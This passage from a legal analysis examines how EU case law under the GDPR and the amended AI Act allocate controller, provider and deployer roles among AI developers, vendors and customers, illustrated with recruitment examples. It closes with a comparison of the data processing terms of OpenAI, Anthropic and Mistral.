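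Joint controllers need not be equally responsible. 5RB notes that they can be involved at different stages and to different degrees. The Court wants national courts to assess each party's level of responsibility from all the circumstances, and the larger party doesn't always bear more of it. For visitors without a Facebook account, the Court thought the fan page owner's responsibility appeared even greater, because opening the page was enough to start the processing of their data. But the Court has never explained how to measure these levels. A joint controller's level of responsibility also gives it little protection against an injured person, who can still claim the whole sum from either party under Article 82. It matters more for the size of fines and for what the companies later recover from each other.

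Courts have to assess control separately for each operation. Fashion ID was therefore not responsible for Facebook's later use of the data, and IAB Europe was not automatically responsible for everything its members did with users' preferences.

Companies can be joint controllers without a formal agreement. In the Lithuanian case, the Court explained that the GDPR's duty to make an agreement applies to parties that are already joint controllers, so companies that fail to make one break the law but are still joint controllers. Converging decisions are enough for joint control, even between an anonymous advertiser and a marketplace that knew nothing about each other.

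### What the rulings imply for developers

Under the cases, a developer becomes a controller mainly through its own interest in the data. Suppose the developer in the CV example hosts its model and charges a fee for each CV. It decides how long its servers keep each CV, and its training decisions largely determine which CVs score well. These choices probably influence the ranking more than Russmedia's headings influenced the false advert. But under *Russmedia*, influence makes a company a controller only if the company pursues a purpose of its own that goes beyond providing the service. A developer that wants only its fee is therefore hard to call a controller of the ranking.

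If the developer's terms also let it train its next model on the CVs, it is a controller for that use. It is less clearly a joint controller of the ranking, because a court could treat the ranking as a separate operation that the developer still performs only for others. Belleflamme expects joint control to arise often where an AI vendor also uses data for training or refinement.

Under *Russmedia*, a right that a developer reserves in its terms could count as evidence of control even if the developer has never used it. A developer could object that its main business is selling access to a model, whereas Russmedia's was publishing the adverts that contained the data. The difference is real, but the developer would be safer deleting a right it does not intend to use. The ruling gives developers a reason to reserve fewer rights in their terms, which a processor label could not do.

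Under the case law, courts are more likely to hold a developer responsible if it keeps CVs for its own use than if it trained a biased model and keeps no data. This is because responsibility under data protection law depends on who uses people's information for their own purposes, which may not be the company that built the fault into the product. The result is awkward if responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm, since the developer may be the only company able to correct a model that marks applicants down for career breaks.

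The reasoning in *IAB Europe* could also apply to some developers. In that case, the association's rules prescribed how its members had to record and share personal data, in a system that served the association's own aims. Many software suppliers can suspend customers who break their acceptable-use rules, but this alone is a weak parallel, because rules that merely forbid certain uses don't determine why a customer processes data. The parallel would be much closer if a developer ran a marketplace for recruiting agents, required every employer and agent to exchange candidate profiles in its format, and excluded anyone who refused.

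The developer of an open-weight model is harder to classify as a controller. Its lack of access to the personal data doesn't rule out control, but it has no continuing say in how a retailer ranks applicants and usually no interest in the result. In all six cases, the controller had organised or commissioned the activity, or opened the channel through which the data flowed. A developer that publishes its weights and has no further contact with those who download them has done none of these things.

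### What the rulings imply for customers

Small customers are more easily held to be joint controllers, as the fan page and "Like" button cases show. Suppose the retailer adds a developer's free chatbot to its careers page to answer questions about vacancies. The chatbot sends every visitor's messages to the developer, which uses them to improve its models. The retailer can't negotiate the terms and never sees the messages, but it has made their collection possible and benefits from the chatbot. It is probably a joint controller of the collection and transmission. It would have to tell visitors about this processing and have a lawful ground for it, even if the developer's documents describe the data flow poorly.

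The table applies the cases to several operations in recruitment. The answers are only probable, because small changes in the facts could alter them.

| Operation | Probable controller | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| A free chatbot on the retailer's careers page collects messages and sends them to the developer, which wants them for training | Retailer and developer jointly | *Fashion ID* |
| The developer trains its next model on those messages | Developer alone | *Fashion ID* |
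| A software firm builds a screening app to the retailer's specification, and the retailer lets it go live | Retailer, even without a signed contract; the firm too, if it has purposes of its own | Lithuanian health app |
| A job site publishes CVs that users upload, arranges them in its own categories and reserves the right to exploit them | Job site and uploader jointly | *Russmedia* |
| A recruiters' association makes its members record applicants' consent in a format it designed | Association and members jointly, for the recording | *IAB Europe* |

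The last two rows don't include a developer. Even if the job site uses a language model to sort CVs into categories, the site, not the developer, decides to publish them in that form.

These customers differ from the retailer with a ranking tool in what they could have done about the harm. Fashion ID could have prevented the unwanted transfer completely by removing the button or by loading it only after a visitor agreed. A retailer can likewise prevent the transfer by removing the chatbot. But if a ranking tool treats women unfairly, the retailer can usually only stop using the tool or have people check its results. It can't correct the scoring, and it may never learn that the scoring is unfair.

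### Does everyone become a joint controller?

Scholars saw the danger of such a broad test early on. Christopher Millard and colleagues warned in the title of a 2019 editorial that, at this rate, everyone would be a joint controller of personal data. In *Responsibility for Data Protection in a Networked World* (2019), René Mahieu, Joris van Hoboken and Hadi Asghari examined the consequences for people who want to see the data that networks of companies hold about them. Michèle Finck returned to the problem in *Cobwebs of control* (2021). The combined objection is that if nearly every participant is a controller, the role no longer identifies who is in charge, and many participants can't carry out duties that the law designed for an organisation in command of its data.

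Before the Court ruled in *Fashion ID*, an Advocate General asked whether an internet provider or even an electricity supplier would also be a joint controller if making processing possible were enough. He also feared that making everyone responsible would leave no one responsible in practice.

Businesses had similar worries. IAB Europe suggested that the fan page judgment could support a strong argument for treating advertisers who use targeted advertising as joint controllers. The Court later found the association itself to be one. After *Russmedia*, the law firm Linklaters called an analysis *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?*

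The usual reply is that *Fashion ID* limits responsibility to the operations for which a party helped to determine both purposes and means. The online shop in that case was responsible for sending data to Facebook but not for what Facebook then did with it. An electricity supplier has no responsibility because it has no purpose of its own for its customers' data.

The limit can save a company a lot of money. Suppose the careers-page chatbot unlawfully sends the messages of 500 visitors to the developer, and the developer then unlawfully trains on them. A court puts each visitor's damage at €200 for the transmission and €300 for the training. If the court treats these as separate operations, visitors can claim up to €100,000 from the retailer, which can then try to recover the developer's share. If it treats them as one joint set of operations, visitors can claim up to €250,000 from the retailer.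 The EDPB advises considering whether operations share a purpose, but that could support either answer, so it is hard to predict how the limit will apply.

The reply works best when processing has clear stages. The shop controlled the transfer of data to Facebook, which ended before Facebook's own use began. Similarly, a developer that receives messages through a retailer's chatbot can't hold the retailer responsible for everything the developer later does with them.

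Dividing the chain into operations works less well when several companies influence the same operation. When the tool scores a CV, the developer's training, the software firm's instructions and the retailer's criteria all affect the score at once, so there is no later stage to separate off. The law can still classify each company as a joint controller, a processor or an outsider for the scoring, but the division will not show which of them caused a low score. The Court's rule that joint controllers may have different levels of responsibility is meant for such situations, but it gives the companies little guidance because the Court hasn't explained how to measure those levels.

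*Russmedia* weakens the reply further. The operator was a joint controller only of the publication on its own site, but it also had to take precautions against unlawful copying by others. Woods notes that this isn't strict liability, so a marketplace that takes appropriate measures isn't liable for every copy. Still, a company's duties for one operation can require it to anticipate what others will do in the next. A developer that is a joint controller of a public service could have a similar duty, for example to make it harder for others to extract sensitive data from it.

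In the Lithuanian case, the Court held that an authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A small customer that had no way of knowing about a vendor's breach therefore has a defence against a fine, which the debate about operations tends to overlook. The defence is limited, because a company can be negligent without realising that it is breaking the law, and a customer that never read the vendor's documents would struggle to rely on it.

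On balance, the reply answers the fear of unlimited responsibility fairly well, but the complaint about powerless controllers only in part. Under the case law, a joint controller is responsible only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps determine, and the requirement of a purpose excludes suppliers that merely make processing possible. But within those operations, a joint controller has the ordinary duties of a controller, even if it lacks the power to perform them.

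Over-inclusion also has a benefit that critics tend to leave out. Facebook wrote the fan page terms, and its customers could only accept them. If those terms had settled the roles, Facebook could have chosen who answered to visitors. Under the Court's test, a visitor can turn to the local company as well as to Facebook, and an authority can act against either. That helps people obtain redress and gives customers some reason to press their vendors for better terms or to leave. The benefit is smaller for a rejected job applicant, because the retailer would be a controller even without these rulings. She would gain more if the test also covered the developer whose model produced her score, but it is least likely to cover a developer that works only for a fee.

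## How the AI Act makes a company a provider or a deployer

Under the AI Act, a developer that works only for a fee is a provider, even if its product never handles personal data. This is the kind of developer that the GDPR's test is least likely to cover. But the AI Act also relies on documents that the vendor writes, and it still does so after Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended it with effect from 27 July 2026.

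### Facts and labels in the definitions

The definitions are in Article 3. The table sorts their elements, using the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces.

| Element | What depends on it | Fact or label |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a system or model, or having it developed | Who is a provider | Fact |
| Putting it on the market or into service | Who is a provider | Mostly fact; free supply counts too |
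| Own name or trademark | Who is a provider | Label: the company chooses whose name the product carries |
| Using a system under one's own authority | Who is a deployer | Fact |
| Intended purpose | Whether a system is high-risk, and so how many duties its provider and deployer have | Label: the provider states it in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation |
| Substantial modification | Whether someone who changes a high-risk system becomes its provider | Mixed: the change and its effects are facts, but the provider's first assessment settles which changes count as foreseen |

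Under the AI Act, a contractual label works less directly than a clause that calls a vendor a processor. A software firm can't make a retailer the provider just by calling it one in the contract. But the firm can describe its product narrowly, and if the retailer then goes beyond that description, the Act may make the retailer the provider.

A company can be a provider without writing any code. If a retailer commissions a CV-ranking tool and runs it under its own name, the retailer is both provider and deployer. The GDPR led to a similar result in the Lithuanian health app case.

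A name on a product suits product law because an authority can check it easily and find the provider without investigating who trained the system. But the name is a poor guide to who can repair a fault, because a company can put its logo on a system it barely understands.

Whether a company is a deployer depends only on its use of the AI system. But a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions for use, so the vendor still determines part of what the deployer has to do.

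### How much the stated purpose counts

Annex III lists uses, such as recruitment and marking exams, rather than technologies, so whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The provider assesses this itself, under the supervision of national authorities.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit how far a vendor can avoid high-risk classification through careful wording. If a vendor presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's examples or marketing promote them. The draft also takes contracts and usage policies into account, although Article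 3's definition of intended purpose doesn't mention them.

This is somewhat closer to a functional test, but most of the evidence is still what the vendor writes, read as a whole. A vendor that contradicts itself would fail, but one that consistently excludes recruitment might pass even if thousands of customers used its product to rank applicants. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm summary, takes from the recent guidance the principle that "it is the provider who determines the intended purpose", and advises businesses to remember this when they write technical and marketing materials.

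Article 6(3) lets a provider treat some Annex III systems as not high-risk depending on what they do, for instance if they only prepare a human assessment. According to Mayer Brown's account of the draft, a system that refers a person to relevant data could qualify, but one that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation could not. The provider must document its reasoning before it sells the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the Act has a procedure for authorities that disagree with the provider's conclusion.

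Two of the 2026 amendments show that EU lawmakers can write rules that a provider can't avoid with a disclaimer. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a component of a product counts as a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever the provider intended. A new ban on AI systems that create realistic intimate images of people without their consent covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Annex III has no equivalent rule for recruitment or exams, so a provider could still keep a chatbot out of the high-risk category by disclaiming those uses.

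### Taking over the provider's role

Article 25(1) lists three events that make another company the provider of a high-risk system. That company may be a distributor, importer, deployer or any other third party, according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

Under Article 25(1)(a), a company becomes the provider if it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A staffing agency that rents out the software firm's CV tool under its own logo would be the provider even if it had not changed the code. The rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. This reservation does not apply to the other two events that make a company a provider.

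The reservation could mean that the agency and the software firm may agree who does the work while the agency remains answerable to the authorities. It could also mean that the contract decides which of them the authorities can hold to the duties. The first reading seems better, because the reservation mentions obligations but not the role itself, and because a company could otherwise sell a tool under its own name and use a contract to escape the duties that follow. The reservation would still be useful on this reading, since the firm that built the tool is much better placed to test it. The Commission's draft guidelines repeat the reservation in a footnote without explaining it.

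**Changing a high-risk system.** Article 25(1)(b) applies when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system and it remains high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is substantial if that assessment did not foresee or plan for it, and if it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose that the provider assessed. Anyone who makes a substantial change needs a new assessment.

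Schnurr traces the idea to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a handbook on EU product rules. Under the guide, a change to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product if the maker did not foresee the change and it changes the hazard or raises the risk. The new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses a tool that its vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department starts to use it for promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the tool on the past year's applications, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu, would be one alone.

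The rule can also fail to cover changes that matter. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, as planned. The alarms may now become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system and no vendor has substantially modified anything. Article 25(1) therefore gives no company a new role, and the hospital depends on the vendors to find the problem through their ordinary monitoring duties.

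Under Article 25(1)(c), a company that makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider, even if it makes no technical change. For example, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the use it has chosen.

This rule comes closest to the GDPR's question of who decides why something happens. But it fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, because a customer can't literally change what someone else intends. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable use outside the intended purpose, but it doesn't specify when such misuse becomes a modification that makes the customer a provider.

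Suppose university teachers use a chat assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the students' papers by hand. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk use to make the university a provider. There is no initial assessment to compare this use with, because the assistant was never high-risk. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers, and he considers the rule poorly suited to AI agents that start doing a high-risk task without anyone deciding that they should.

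### How the first assessment shifts later burdens

A modification is substantial only if the first assessment did not foresee it, so how broadly the vendor drafts that assessment affects who has to pay for later ones. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice for providers. A broad first assessment takes the vendor more work at the start, but customers can then make more changes without triggering a new assessment and becoming providers themselves.

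Two customers who make the same change to identical CV-screening tools can have different roles under the Act, depending on what their vendors foresaw. Suppose one vendor tests its tool for shortlists of between 5% and 50% of applicants and records these limits, while the other tests only the default setting of 10%. A customer of each then sets the shortlist to 40% of applicants, and in both cases women's chances of reaching it fall compared with men's. The first vendor remains the provider because it foresaw the change. The second vendor didn't foresee it, so its customer becomes the provider if the shift is large enough to affect compliance with the Act's requirements.

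The vendor usually sets these limits without an outside check. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve independent assessment bodies among the uses in Annex III, so a recruitment vendor assesses its own product.

A vendor can't avoid the rule by claiming to have foreseen everything. For systems that keep learning after their sale, the Act exempts only changes that the provider determined in advance and documented, and in Schnurr's view these must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Customers who know to ask can also choose a vendor whose assessment covers more. The arrangement is at least fairly predictable, because a customer that can see the limits knows which settings it may change.

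Schnurr would like official lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, similar to those for medical software. He also suggests periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. He would generally leave routine updates out of the rule so that companies are not afraid to improve their systems. This would suit the technology companies that support the series he writes in, but the argument is reasonable, since applicants do not benefit when a company puts off correcting a bias to avoid a new assessment.

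### What the first provider still owes

Once another company takes over under Article 25(1), Article 25(2) ends the first provider's role for that specific system. The first provider must then cooperate closely with its successor. The 2026 amendment specifies three things that this includes where they are relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways in which the system fails
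- targeted technical access, for example for testing

This improves the new provider's position. Schnurr noted in June 2026, before the final text appeared, that the extent of the help was still undetermined. But the duty does not override trade secrets, so disputes about how much a vendor must reveal are likely.

The duty does not apply if the first provider "has clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The original Act described this exception as a release from handing over documentation, and the amended text extends the release to cooperation in general.

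The table shows the effect the exception can have when a vendor sells a chat assistant to a university, which later uses it to mark exams. The assistant and the university's conduct are the same in each row.

| What the vendor wrote | Vendor's position | University's position |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant suits any task; no exclusions | Provider of a high-risk system from the start, if authorities follow the draft guidelines | Deployer |
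| The assistant is for drafting letters and emails | No longer the provider of this system, but must help | Provider, with the vendor's help |
| The assistant is for drafting letters and emails, and customers must not turn it into a high-risk system | No longer the provider, and owes no help under Article 25(2) | Provider, without that help |

A vendor that wants as few duties as possible will choose the last version, which takes only one sentence. The vendor then no longer has to share what it knows about the assistant's weaknesses, though it knows just as much as before and a student who gets an unfair mark suffers the same harm.

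A fair argument for the exception is that a small company that sells a writing assistant should not have to support exam-marking projects it never wanted, and that the university knew the terms when it subscribed. If the university gives up its plan because the documentation is missing, the exclusion has worked as intended. The exception causes a problem if the university goes ahead anyway, because it then has to assess a system whose limitations the vendor may not disclose.

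Schnurr notes that it is still unclear how a vendor must word the exclusion and whether it must back it up with technical barriers. The exception is also loosely drafted. It disapplies "this paragraph", which, read literally, includes the sentence that ends the first provider's role, so the vendor would remain a provider alongside the university. But the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation, so the drafters probably meant to remove only those duties. The exception also makes little sense for rebranding and substantial modification, since both concern systems that are already high-risk.

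The developer of a general-purpose model must also keep documentation available for companies that build the model into their own systems, and a ban on high-risk uses does not remove this duty. Developers of most models released under free and open-source licences are exempt. For other developers, the duty fills part of the gap, but it covers only the model, not the finished assistant that the university bought.

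### The written agreement with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies parts of it to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since July 2026 the article has expressly listed AI models among these parts. It exempts free and open-source tools, except general-purpose models.

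This contract sets out the practical details of assistance that the law already requires, and does not assign a role. In his companion paper on information sharing, Schnurr concludes that the parties can agree on the form and extent of this assistance but can't waive it altogether.

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk uses, so it conflicts with Article 25(2). Suppose a vendor's terms forbid customers to turn its assistant into a high-risk system, and a software firm builds a recruiting tool on it anyway. Under Article 25(2), the vendor does not have to help the firm as the assistant's original provider, but under Article 25(4) it may still have to help as the supplier of a component.

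Schnurr proposes that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses by saying so clearly. The exclusion would not count if a supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and either the supplier's marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew of the use and had accepted it. This is a sensible compromise because it protects suppliers that are unaware of the use while giving more weight to a supplier's conduct than to its wording. The same approach would improve Article 25(2), which requires only a clear statement.

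The article also assumes that the provider can reach its suppliers. In a long chain the provider may not know who they all are, so Schnurr would have each supplier collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. Only suppliers with a direct contract about the high-risk system would owe the provider anything. This is practical, but it makes a company's duties to the provider depend on its place in the chain of contracts. A developer that sells through a cloud company would have no direct contract with the provider and so would owe it nothing, however much the developer's model affects the result.

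Schnurr comes closer to a functional test on how much information a provider may ask of a supplier. The more the supplier's input influences the system's risks, the more information the supplier should have to give. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for agreements between providers and suppliers, and it would be useful to include a simple way to measure that influence.

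### The one-third threshold for modified models

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the resulting model, a separate role from provider of a system built on it. The Commission explained when fine-tuning makes a company the model's provider in guidelines of 18 July 2025, which are not legally binding (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Mayer Brown gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but Schnurr's paper of June 2026 still cites the July 2025 version.

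Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose). Because this is hard to judge, the Commission uses the number of calculations the changes require as an indicator. The company counts as the provider if that number is more than a third of the number used to train the original model.

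For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations uses this share of the threshold:

10²¹ ÷ 10²⁵ = 1/10,000

Using 10²¹ operations is already a lot of fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model with 100 billion parameters, 10²¹ operations are enough for about 1.7 billion tokens, or 1.7 million CVs of 1,000 tokens each. To reach the threshold, the company would need about 17 billion CVs, roughly two for every person alive.

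A modifier often can't find out how much compute the developer used. If it can't estimate the amount either, the guidelines substitute 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others. Using 10²⁵ lowers the threshold to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the fine-tuning above still uses about 1/3,300 of that.

The test depends on the amount of compute used, so no vendor can change the result by redrafting its terms. But that amount doesn't measure how the model's behaviour changed. The software firm could use a few thousand past hiring decisions to train the model to mark down candidates with career gaps, with a tiny fraction of the threshold compute. It could also write the same preference into the model's standing instructions, which requires no training. Another company might use far more compute to teach the model Estonian without affecting how it ranks English CVs.

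The threshold is easier to defend in light of the duties that depend on it. A modifier that becomes the provider of a general-purpose model has to document only its own changes, such as the training data it added. A firm that added a few thousand examples would therefore have little to document even without the exemption. The firm is still responsible for its recruiting tool, because the tool is high-risk and the firm is its provider, regardless of how much compute it used to modify the model.

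The compute threshold works least well for a small change to a model that nobody has yet built into a high-risk system. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, uses far less compute than the threshold to train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and publishes the new version. The indicator suggests that this person is not the provider, even though the change may have greatly increased the model's risk. The guidelines' underlying criterion of a significant change would fit this case much better. An authority that cared about influence would use the threshold as a first filter and then look at what the modified model can do.

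### Transferred and shared responsibility

The AI Act passes the provider's role from one company to another, whereas the GDPR can make a second company a controller without releasing the first. If a retailer turns a software firm's general document-sorting product into a CV-ranking tool, the retailer replaces the firm as the provider of that system. Under the GDPR, the retailer's decision makes it a controller, but the firm keeps whatever role it had.

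A transfer has the advantage of putting one company clearly in charge of carrying out the conformity assessment and keeping the documents. If there were two providers, each might assume that the other had run the tests. A transfer also avoids having to measure each joint controller's level of responsibility.

However, the company that gives up the role may be the only one able to correct the fault. The retailer in the example has to ensure that the system is accurate and check it for bias, but it can't retrain a model it doesn't hold. It needs the firm's knowledge to meet these duties. Article 25(2) requires the firm to help, but the firm can avoid this obligation with a clear statement. Small companies may submit simplified technical documentation, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to somewhat larger ones, but the retailer would still lack any information the firm hadn't given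 it.

The transfer applies only to the specific system, so the software firm remains the provider of the product it sells to everyone else, and the developer remains the provider of its general-purpose model. The AI Act also leaves the GDPR intact, so a firm that is no longer the system's provider may still be a processor or controller. That role matters to rejected applicants because the AI Act has no compensation rule like the GDPR's.

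### Start dates and missing guidelines

Article 25 and the deployer's duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

A further exemption lets a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules start go on selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A CV tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Its vendor would have a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the tool fairer.

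Technical standards are also late. A company that follows an official harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the matching requirements. But as of its October 2026 update, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists only one such standard as published, on quality management, and the others are still in development.

The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The Commission's announcement *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes both in its plans, which MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) dates to early December 2025. The Commission was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines in May 2026, and neither set appears to have come out by early December 2026. The guidelines on high-risk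 classification are further along, with a public consultation on the draft that ran until 23 July 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*).

Until the guidelines appear, a vendor drafting terms for 2027 can't be sure how clearly it has to exclude high-risk uses, and its customers can't be sure which changes will make them providers. The vendor can reduce its risk by writing a broad exclusion and a narrow description of the product, but a customer that has to accept standard terms has no similar protection.

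## What AI vendors' contracts say about roles

A company can accept OpenAI's or Anthropic's business terms simply by starting to use the service. The terms include a data processing agreement in which the vendor has already assigned the roles. OpenAI's current agreement (OpenAI, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) on 24 February 2025, and the *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) of the French developer Mistral AI on 12 March 2026.

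Other documents cover liability and permitted uses. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* date from June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online terms. OpenAI replaced the May 2025 version of its services agreement in January 2026, but ConductAtlas reports the same liability cap in its summary of the new version. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, add rules for particular products.

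The table compares the three vendors. OpenAI's entries on training, misuse and barred uses come from the May 2025 agreement.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default roles | OpenAI is a processor | Customer is the controller, Anthropic the processor | Customer is the controller, Mistral the processor, with exceptions |
| Training on customers' content | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | Prohibited | Allowed unless the customer has opted out; Mistral is then a controller |
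| Action against misuse | OpenAI may use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse | Anthropic may keep data after the contract ends if it needs them to combat harmful use | Mistral moderates content automatically, as a controller |
| Debugging and statistics | No separate role | Debugging and quality checks count as work for the customer | Debugging counts as work for the customer; Mistral is a controller for usage and billing statistics |
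| Barred uses | Breaking OpenAI's policies; building competing models | Breaking Anthropic's policies; building competing products | Breaking Mistral's usage policy |
| Left to the customer | Judging whether outputs are accurate and suitable | Judging whether outputs are suitable and need human review | Informing people and answering their requests about their data |
| Changes | OpenAI may update its services; customers may leave if an update materially reduces what they do | Anthropic may change its commercial terms 30 days after posting the new text | Mistral may update its description of the processing |
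| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' payments, according to ConductAtlas |

### The same activity under different labels

OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all act against misuse, but only Mistral calls itself a controller when it does so. OpenAI describes itself as a processor that handles customers' data only to deliver its services, although its May 2025 agreement also lets it use their content to enforce its own policies. Anthropic also does not call itself a controller for the data it keeps to combat harmful use.

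If the vendors do much the same thing, these labels can't all be right under the GDPR's functional test. A vendor could argue that watching for abuse is part of a processor's duty to keep data secure. That is convincing for outside attacks on the service, but less so when the vendor checks whether the customer is obeying the vendor's rules, because the customer would hardly have ordered that check for its own purposes. Mistral's label therefore seems more accurate for enforcement, though it gives Mistral more duties towards the people whose data it reads.

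The three contracts fit the GDPR's test better on training. Anthropic promises not to train on customers' content, so it has no training purpose that would make it a controller. Mistral reserves the right to train and accepts the role of controller for that training. Mistral reworded four sentences of its agreement in July 2026, as ConductAtlas recorded, but kept this arrangement.

When a user clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in Mistral's app, Mistral may train on the rating together with the input and output it refers to. A recruiter could easily miss that giving a poor CV summary a thumbs-down may hand the CV to Mistral. The retailer would need a lawful ground for that disclosure, and may not know about the click.

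Roles also vary between a single vendor's products. Under OpenAI's *Ad Tools DPA*, the company is a processor only for "Restricted Processing". In July 2026, OpenAI published a separate *ChatGPT Sites Data Processing Addendum* for individual subscribers whose published websites collect personal data. A person who builds a club's sign-up page in ChatGPT can therefore have a data processing agreement with OpenAI.

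### Instructions that the vendor writes

As a processor, OpenAI must follow the customer's documented instructions. It defines these as its own data processing addendum, its services agreement with the order form, and whatever the customer enters through OpenAI's tools. Anthropic and Mistral also count their agreements among the customer's instructions. OpenAI's addendum includes an instruction that OpenAI drafted, introduced by the words "Customer hereby instructs OpenAI Ireland Limited".

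Under the contract, the retailer or software firm instructs the vendor, although the vendor has written most of the instructions. The EDPB accepts this arrangement, but a clause under which the vendor follows instructions gives an authority very little evidence of who decided the purposes and means of the processing.

The EDPB also expects the vendor to describe the processing in detail, so that the customer knows what it is approving. OpenAI gives the nature and purpose of its processing as "The performance of the Services under the Agreement". Anthropic and Mistral both list "None" under special categories of personal data, the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health or trade union membership. CVs often contain such information, so a retailer that sends them to either company under the standard text is probably relying on a description that doesn't fit its use.

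OpenAI makes the customer responsible for "certain configurations and design decisions", such as how long to keep data. That is reasonable for settings the customer can change. But a retailer using the model to screen job applicants can choose a retention period and has no setting for how heavily the model counts a gap in employment against them.

Anthropic's commercial terms require interpretation "with neither party considered the drafter". In many countries, courts read an unclear standard term against whoever wrote it, and this clause is meant to remove that protection. It could matter in a dispute between Anthropic and a customer, but a data protection authority would have no reason to follow it when deciding who controls the data.

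A large enough buyer can get different terms. In a version for US government customers, Anthropic accepts that a federal body needs to comply only with federal law when carrying out its obligations under the data processing addendum, a concession few retailers could get.

### Uses that the vendor leaves to the customer

The vendors leave their customers to judge outputs. Anthropic makes the customer decide whether an output suits its use and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and requires oversight that fits the task and its possible consequences. This makes some sense in recruitment, because the retailer decides whether a person reads the rejected CVs, but it works less well for bias, which a recruiter can't see by reviewing outputs one at a time.

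OpenAI also writes that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. Under the AI Act, that statement counts towards the services' intended purpose. Under the same OpenAI document, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare must verify its output, exercise independent professional judgement about patients, and not use it to analyse medical images.

The two passages are compatible if hospitals use the product for letters and paperwork. But the rules on decisions about patients suggest that OpenAI expects some use closer to treatment. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an exclusion would not count if the vendor's marketing contradicts it, so the general disclaimer may not settle what the product is for.

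### New terms and longer chains

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must notify a customer if an update materially reduces what its services can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on thirty days' notice. An update could immediately lower part-time workers in the rankings that the software firm's customers receive, without removing any function. This clause would probably not entitle the firm to a warning about such an update.

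The vendors also reserve the right to add subprocessors. Customers have 30 days to object under OpenAI's contract, 15 under Anthropic's and 10 under Mistral's. If a customer and OpenAI can't agree on a solution, either may end the affected service. Mistral's contract gives that right to Mistral.

Small changes in wording can reduce what customers learn. Schneider (2025), in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA and stops notifying of such changes*, compared two versions of Mistral's agreement for Open Terms Archive, a project that records such changes. In February 2025, Mistral added the United States to Ireland as a place where it handled personal data on Google's cloud. In the same revision, it stopped promising to announce any change to its list of subprocessors and promised to announce only additions and replacements. Google was already on the list, so Mistral no longer had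 to notify customers when it used Google's cloud in a new country.

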